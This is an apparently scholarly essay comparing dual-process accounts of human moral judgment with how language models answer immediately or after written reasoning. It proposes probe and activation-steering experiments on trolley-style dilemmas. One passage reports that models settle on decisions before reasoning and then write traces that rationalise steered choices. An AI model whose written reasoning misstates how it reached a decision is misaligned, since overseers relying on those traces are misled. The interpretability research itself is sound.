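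A missing marker is more informative if experimenters first check that their test can detect one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) did this for a probe in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. The probe found almost no sign of a model's final answer at certain points in its reasoning. They then injected an artificial signal for that answer into the activations, and the probe detected it at a tenth of the full strength. This shows only that the probe can detect signals like the injected one. In another comparison, one of their probes did not train reliably, and they did not treat that failure as evidence that the information was absent.

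A similar check for dilemmas would use a case with no better option, such as the fork with five people on each track. If a model still appears certain which way to send the trolley, the format can't show its uncertainty, and its apparent certainty about the original trolley case is little evidence that it is certain.

### De Neys's objection to separate answers

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), De Neys rejects, as a general rule, the premise that intuition and deliberation reach different answers. He calls this premise exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce the answer that theorists credit to deliberation. It may seem the safest of the four premises because popular accounts of the two processes usually begin with it.

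De Neys argues partly from experiments. If an answer required deliberation, it should become rare when experimenters prevent people from deliberating. But in a large study of reasoning biases, time pressure and similar constraints lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. A review of experiments on cooperation found that limits on deliberation raised the share of cooperative choices by about three percent on average. The two-response experiments, including his own with Bago, also support his case. De Neys concedes that such results can never refute exclusivity completely, because no deadline rules out all deliberation.

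His other argument concerns how people know when to deliberate. Suppose that only deliberation can register the five lives in the trolley case. Someone whose intuition is to refuse would have to deliberate to discover that there was anything to deliberate about. De Neys considers several ways out:

- A quick, low-effort check might detect the conflict. But if it can find the other answer, that answer doesn't need effortful deliberation, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuition.
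- A separate monitoring system might compare the two answers. It would still have to wait for deliberation to produce one of them.
- Both processes might run all the time. That would waste the effort that intuition is supposed to save.
- People might never start deliberating on their own. This is coherent, but it doesn't explain those who do.

He concludes that intuition must be able to supply both answers, and that deliberation begins when they are similar in strength. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1, the uncertainty is

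U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls back below it. It can strengthen one intuition, suppress the other or generate a new answer. The table applies the formula to invented strengths, with a threshold of 0.8.

| Case | Intuition against acting | Intuition for acting | U | Does the person deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trolley case | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
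| Pushing a man off the footbridge | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Swapped trolley case | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

As in the model of evenly matched tendencies, only the difference between the two strengths matters, so this person refuses quickly in the footbridge case despite having two opposed intuitions. They should still be less sure than in the swapped trolley case, because U is 0.5 rather than 0.2. A good measure of confidence might therefore reveal a conflict that the length of their reasoning does not.

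*Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* provides some direct support for this account. In its experiment, 263 people judged probabilities from the make-up of a group and a stereotypical description of one member. In a typical problem of this kind, a sample contains 995 men and five women, and the person drawn from it likes shopping. The researchers increased the conflict by making some descriptions suggest two opposite stereotypes at once. People then took longer, felt less confident and relied more on the make-up of the group. These were not moral problems, but the researchers changed the strength of the conflict directly, which few studies do.

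If De Neys is right, a model that gives the same verdict with and without reasoning behaves as most people do, so the absence of a reversal can't show that the model lacks something people have. A missing drop in confidence is more informative, because his account predicts lower confidence on a dilemma with two evenly matched considerations. If a well-checked test found no drop, that would suggest that one consideration dominates in the model or that the other does not register at all.

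### What remains of the human split

Feiman, one of more than 60 researchers who commented on De Neys's paper, objected to the tasks that both sides of the debate rely on. He compared using them to studying how people walk by tying a heavy weight to their ankles, which would show how weights interfere with walking but not how well people walk.

Feiman's main example comes from Jean Piaget's research on children. Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins and then spread one row out so that it looked longer. Children as old as six said the rows no longer had the same number of coins, and Piaget concluded that they could not yet reason about number. Later researchers removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood a good deal about number. De Neys agreed that two conflicting intuitions are not the only case worth studying, and noted that his account also covers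 problems that prompt one intuition or none. His reply does not answer the complaint about competence, which concerns what psychologists can learn from their experiments.

Feiman's objection applies to models too. Wu and Deng's models gave almost no weight to consequences when a norm conflicted with them, but this does not show whether the models could weigh consequences at all. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask them about consequences with no norm involved, and about norms with no lives at stake, before combining the two.

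Greene accepts that utilitarian judgments are not reliably slower, but argues that different systems produce the two responses. His strongest evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Koenigs and colleagues' patients gave more utilitarian answers than other people, while patients with damage to the hippocampus, or to a part of the amygdala involved in goal-directed choice, gave fewer. Greene relates the two responses to different ways of learning. In one, people value an action, such as pushing someone, directly from past reward or punishment. In the other, they work out what the action would cause and value the outcome. He thinks both responses can come to mind quickly, but only the utilitarian one depends on explicitly understanding the harms and benefits. De Neys replied that his account allows for such differences, because an intuitive utilitarian answer need not have all the features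 of a deliberate one. In his experiments with Bago, people justified the intuitive answers less often.

In *The distinction between long-term knowledge and short-term control processes*, Shiffrin, Schneider and Logan (2023) defend another version of the split, between knowledge stored in long-term memory and the processes that control short-term memory. The table compares these versions with what a language model has.

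| Version of the human split | Support in people | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition and deliberation produce different answers | Weak, according to De Neys | Different verdicts with reasoning off and on |
| One process runs briefly or at length | Compatible with most of the behavioural evidence | Short or long reasoning traces |
| One system values actions and another values outcomes | Studies of brain damage | None obvious |
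| Stored knowledge differs from short-term control | A long tradition of memory research | Trained weights, and the text of the prompt and trace |

Language models have rough counterparts to the distinctions between short and long thinking and between stored and short-term information, but they are most likely to lack Greene's version of the divide between intuition and deliberation. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) draws a similar parallel between intuition and learned action values, and between deliberation and planning, but notes that no single architecture is the clear candidate for reproducing this division in artificial agents. Missing markers are poor evidence about Greene's version because markers reflect how evenly two responses compete, not which systems produced them. A better test would change a detail that affects only the outcome, such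 as by adding that the lever is broken. Any value that training had attached to pulling levers should stay the same, while a judgment about outcomes should change.

### One process with two signals

Finding markers does not establish a split between intuition and deliberation either, because a single process could produce every marker. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Computational models of dual system reasoning* using race models, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately until one answer reaches a threshold and wins. Confidence depends on how far ahead the winner is.

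They fitted six such models to data from people who answered reasoning problems first under a deadline and then at leisure. The simplest model used the same settings for both answers, while others let the settings change for the second, as one would expect if deliberation worked differently. The simplest model had the best average score on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra settings, and it was the best choice for about 70 percent of individuals. It also reproduced the main patterns in response time, accuracy and confidence. The results are preliminary, the problems were not moral ones, and data from a minority of people fitted a model in which low confidence changed the threshold for the second answer. But the results show that a drop in confidence on conflict problems does not require two kinds of thinking.

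A race between the rule against killing and the number of lives would also produce the other markers. When both signals are strong, they finish close together and confidence is low. If the signals slow each other down, the race takes longer. If they contain random noise, a second race can have a different winner, which would look like a reversal. A language model that described a narrow win in words would hedge. The last row of the Bayesian table covers this case, where finding a marker barely changes the probability of a split.

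### Immediate answers and written reasoning

Researchers often call fast, effortless thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) applies these labels to models, likening settings without reasoning to System 1 and settings with a lot of reasoning to System 2.

The architecture gives the comparison some support. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that a model produces each word in a single pass through its layers and has no built-in way to go back and check an assumption. Once it writes out its steps, it can reread them, much as a person uses a notepad. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent because it made many more mistakes of other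 kinds.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, reverse the comparison and model the human mind as a language model. In their theory, a fast judgment is an immediate completion or a short chain of thought, and a slow one is a long chain. A memory task such as Białek and De Neys's dots interrupts the long chain by repeatedly occupying the mental workspace where it unfolds. Practised responses survive because they need few steps. On this account, a person feels conflicted when their network gives substantial probability to two incompatible continuations. Deliberation is a learned habit of, in effect, writing until one of them dominates.

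The theory explains why memory load could leave conflict detection intact. But it assumes that models resemble people, so it is not independent evidence that they do. It also does not posit a second system, so even if it is right, a model could show human-like markers without having two kinds of process.

A model's immediate answer may not be its intuition, and its trace may not be its deliberation. GPT-4 solved 88 percent of Hagendorff and colleagues' reflection questions when they forbade it to explain its reasoning, and 95 percent when they did not, so it mostly did not need written steps to avoid the trap. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a written chain of thought may be pattern matching that imitates the format of deliberate reasoning. The argument is theoretical, and a trace that changes the answer would count against its strongest form.

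Models also differ from people in how they start to deliberate. In De Neys's account, people switch from intuition to deliberation when they are uncertain. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), current systems typically run in one fixed mode for each problem, so the user or developer decides beforehand whether the model will reason. When a model does reason, the length of its trace can still vary with the problem's difficulty, as it did in Davidson's study.

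The model may also have largely made its decision before it writes the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would use a software tool to answer a request. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes could distinguish the two decisions with a score above 90 percent, where chance is 50. Pushing the activations towards or away from using a tool changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions at the strongest settings, depending on the model and task. Pushing them along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

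In its reasoning traces, the model often justified the altered decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool adjusted the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after the intervention it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. In most conditions the intervention also made the reasoning longer, as one would expect if the added signal competed with the evidence in the request. Reasoning did not make decisions harder to change. In one test, the strongest push towards using a tool changed 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned and 29 percent when it did not.

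A probe for a model's answer may pick up the next word instead of a decision. Han and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations just before it named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 97 percent of the time, but the final answer only 22 percent of the time, close to chance. With a different model and task, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate mentioned, and the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. This problem is smaller for Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the next word was the start of the reasoning and their intervention changed what the models did.

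Tool use is also very different from a moral dilemma, where written reasoning can matter more. Reblitz-Richardson found that, compared with neutral text, even 64 tokens of reasoning about the stakes made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to choose a wrongful option, by 0.205. Reasoning of the same length had no clear effect on OLMo-3. Reasoning also reduced wrongful choices in scenarios without the incentive to do wrong, so its effect is not specific to conflicts between duty and temptation.

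### An experiment to separate the views

A better experiment would test whether the considerations enter a model's judgment before it reasons, and whether each one still affects the verdict when the model answers immediately. It could use newly written dilemmas, each in three versions. In the conflict version, a rule forbids an action that would save more people, and in the no-conflict version, the forbidden action would save fewer. The third version is a close call with no rule at stake, such as a rescue boat that can reach only one of two groups of nearly equal size. The experimenters would use a separate test to choose close calls that leave the model about as unsure as the conflict versions do. Half of the rules should require action, as in some of Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's cases.

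The model would answer immediately, and then after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, the lengths used in *Think Before You Lie*. In a control condition, it would write the same amount of neutral text. The experimenters would record the probabilities of both answers at each point. They would also let some traces finish uninterrupted, since forcing an answer can change it.

Next, the experimenters would find one internal signal for the rule and another for the number of lives, using simple cases where only one of them matters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) offers a suitable method. It compares a model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers before its reasoning begins, and randomises the option letters so that the signal reflects the answer rather than its label. The experimenters would then suppress each signal, in some runs only while the model reads the dilemma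 and in others only while it writes. As a control, they would suppress unrelated directions of the same size.

The table shows the predicted probability of "yes" on the conflict version under two views, again using the invented strengths of −1.5 for the rule and +2 for the lives.

| Signal suppressed throughout | Both considerations shape the immediate answer: immediate | Same view: after reasoning | Lives matter only after reasoning: immediate | Same view: after reasoning |
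|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Rule against killing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Number of lives | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If both considerations shape the immediate answer, suppressing the lives signal should change that answer. If the lives matter only once the model reasons, suppressing the signal should change only the reasoned answer. The second result would be good evidence for a split between immediate and reasoned answers, of the kind De Neys doubts in people.

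If the model reacts only to difficulty, suppressing the difficulty signal should make it more certain on both the conflict versions and the close calls, and suppressing the rule signal should have no systematic effect. If the model has only learned to sound conflicted, its answers should be as firm on the conflict version as on the no-conflict version, however much it hedges.

The experiment could not show whether immediate and extended reasoning differ in kind or only in amount, a question De Neys considers neither tractable nor important even for people. A model in which both considerations shape the immediate answer could still use its reasoning to reweigh them, and a single process that ran for longer might do the same. If suppressing the signals changed nothing, the experimenters would need, before interpreting that result, to add an artificial signal of known strength and confirm that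 removing it changes the verdict.
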